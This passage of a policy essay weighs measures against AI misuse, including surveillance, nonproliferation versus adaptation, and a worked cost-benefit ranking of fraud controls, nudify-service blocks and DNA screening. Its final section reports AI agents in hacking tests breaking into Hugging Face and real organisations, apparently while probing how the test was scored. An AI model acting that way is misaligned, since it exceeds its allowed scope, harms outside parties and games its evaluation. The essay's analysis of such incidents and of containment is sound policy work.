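Small risks add up across governments too. If 190 states each ran a Panopticon, and each had an independent 1% chance per decade of falling to a ruler who used it to stay in power permanently, the chance that this would happen at least once in a decade would be 85%. The 1% is invented, but a system meant to protect against a few bad actors is unusually dangerous if one of them controls it.

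Bostrom's narrower proposals avoid most of this. They include background checks in certain laboratories, licences for amateur biology, and DNA synthesis by a few closely monitored suppliers instead of machines that anyone can buy. These measures affect thousands of specialists rather than billions of people. They would not stop an "easy nuke", but nobody has found one, and the biological dangers in the published research still depend on laboratories and materials. Bostrom's best reply is that in some scenarios, a surveillance system would have to exist before the discovery. That justifies studying how to limit and supervise such a system, but only weakly supports building one for a technology that may be impossible.

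### Preventing spread, or preparing for it

Controls outside the model take time to set up, and efforts to keep dangerous AI capabilities from spreading affect how much time is available. Helen Toner (2025), a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* that preventing this spread should not be the main goal, because it requires increasingly intrusive control as a capability gets cheaper. She recommends using the period before the capability becomes widespread as an "adaptation buffer" to give society time to prepare.

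*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes what such preparation could involve. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected once a given capability has spread to a given extent. A measure can help people avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. For sexual fakes, blocking payments helps avoid the harmful use, and removing the pictures quickly helps remedy its effects. Defence is harder because a victim can do little to stop a stranger from using an ordinary photograph.

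The two approaches depend on each other. Suppose a capability will be widely available in six months and a defence takes 12 months to prepare. If work starts now, society is exposed for six months. Delaying the spread by three months cuts the exposure to three months. If nobody starts until the capability has spread, society is exposed for 12 months, no matter how long the spread was delayed.

Real delays look short by this measure. Open-weight models catch up with closed ones at hacking in less time than Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine took to reach authorisation. According to 王, the US screening policy alone will take 340 days to introduce.

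Toner's approach therefore fits fraud and most hacking, where society can survive the early cases and improve its defences. It suits pandemics less well, because preparing for one takes years and the first attack may be catastrophic. Restricting a few dangerous biological capabilities is more useful there, even if only temporarily. For sexual fakes, adaptation is the only option left, because the models have already spread.

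### A worked example of ranking

A government with limited money has to compare these measures somehow. The example below uses invented numbers, and its purpose is to show which of them decide the order. Each measure gets $100 million a year, and its score is

score = w × E × r × (1 − s) − c

E is the expected harm per year, r is the share of it that $100 million prevents before offenders adapt, and s is the share of that prevented harm that returns through substitution. The cost of side effects, such as delayed payments, is c. The weight w is 1 unless the government wants to count rare extremes for more than their expected harm.

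One point equals the harm of $1 million lost to fraud. Expressing sexual abuse in these points requires a moral judgment that cannot be derived from data. In the example, the pandemic's assumed yearly probability is one in 10,000 and its assumed harm is 3 million points, so E is 300.

| | Frequent fraud | Targeted sexual abuse | Rare pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Call-backs and payment delays | Payment and hosting blocks on nudify services | DNA screening |
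| Expected harm per year (E) | 1,000 | 400 | 300 |
| Share prevented (r) | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| Share that returns (s) | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Side effects (c) | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Score with w = 1 | 25 | 40 | 10 |

Fraud causes the most harm here, but the measure against sexual abuse ranks first because spending $100 million prevents a larger share of that abuse than of fraud. DNA screening ranks last.

The order changes when the pandemic gets more weight and the other two harms keep a weight of 1.

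| Weight on the pandemic | Fraud | Sexual abuse | Pandemic | Best measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 40 | 10 | Blocks on nudify services |
| 2.5 | 25 | 40 | 32.5 | Blocks on nudify services |
| 10 | 25 | 40 | 145 | DNA screening |

DNA screening overtakes the fraud measure at a weight of 2 and the measure against sexual abuse at a weight of 3. A government might choose a higher weight because society recovers from fraud every year but might not recover from the worst pandemics.

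A government could also reach the same result without any special weight by raising the yearly probability from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, which has the same effect as a weight of 10. Nobody knows the real probability to within a factor of ten. A government that considers both probabilities equally likely should use their average, 5.5 in 10,000, which puts DNA screening first with a score of 77.5. The higher estimate accounts for most of that average, so a frightening guess can determine how a budget is spent unless someone demands evidence for it.

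Substitution is easier to change than the probability of a pandemic. If a law covering every supplier cut substitution (s) for DNA screening from 50% to 10%, screening's score at a weight of 1 would rise from 10 to 22. Screening's effect on attempts matters most while attempts are rare, because halving them barely reduces the chance of an attack once one is almost certain.

The best measure shouldn't get all the money, because the first $100 million usually buys the easiest gains. If a second $100 million spent against nudify services prevented half as much harm as the first and had the same side effects, it would score 19. The first $100 million spent against fraud would then be the better choice, with a score of 25.

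Some measures reduce more than one harm. Suppose spending $100 million on vaccines and respirators prevents 5% of the harm from a pandemic, 10% of that benefit is lost to substitution, and there are no side effects. Against deliberate pandemics alone, the score is 13.5. If natural pandemics cause another 1,500 points of expected harm per year, the same spending scores 81, more than any measure in the first table. Counting only deliberate attacks would make this spending look like a poor investment.

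### Misuse and harm that nobody intended

AI systems have also caused harm without a malicious user. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

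The case for putting misuse first is that it already has many identifiable victims. This argument does not depend on any theory about the goals of future AI, and investigators can often establish who did what. Controls such as call-backs and DNA screening also use existing institutions. Fraudsters will work around each new safeguard, whereas a developer has strong reasons to fix a model that attacks its partners.

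People who rank other risks higher can point out that the July incident involved some of the most capable systems, inside a company that was trying to run a safe test. Careful customer checks would not have helped, because no customer took part. As AI systems become more general, unintended harm could grow much larger, and only a very general system could hold power against human resistance. There is also no equivalent of arrest for an AI system that has copied itself to thousands of computers.

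The incidents prove that harm without malicious intent is possible in practice, but they don't settle the dispute, because a break-in during a test falls far short of a loss of human control. They also show that intent is a poor guide to how an organisation under attack should respond. Hugging Face had to find the intruders, shut them out and repair its systems, just as it would have against criminals.

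Several measures therefore deserve funding whichever risk is greater. Repairing software and watching networks for intruders protects against both hackers and runaway agents. DNA screening works for orders from AI agents as well as from people, as long as the supplier verifies who is responsible for the order. Pandemic equipment works however the outbreak began, and a duty to report serious incidents quickly would help other companies recognise an attack before they know who or what is behind it.

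Keeping a powerful model inside the company that built it stops outsiders from misusing it, but the company's own AI agents can still attack someone during a test. A company that withholds a model because it is dangerous should therefore also isolate it more strictly from the internet while its staff are using it.
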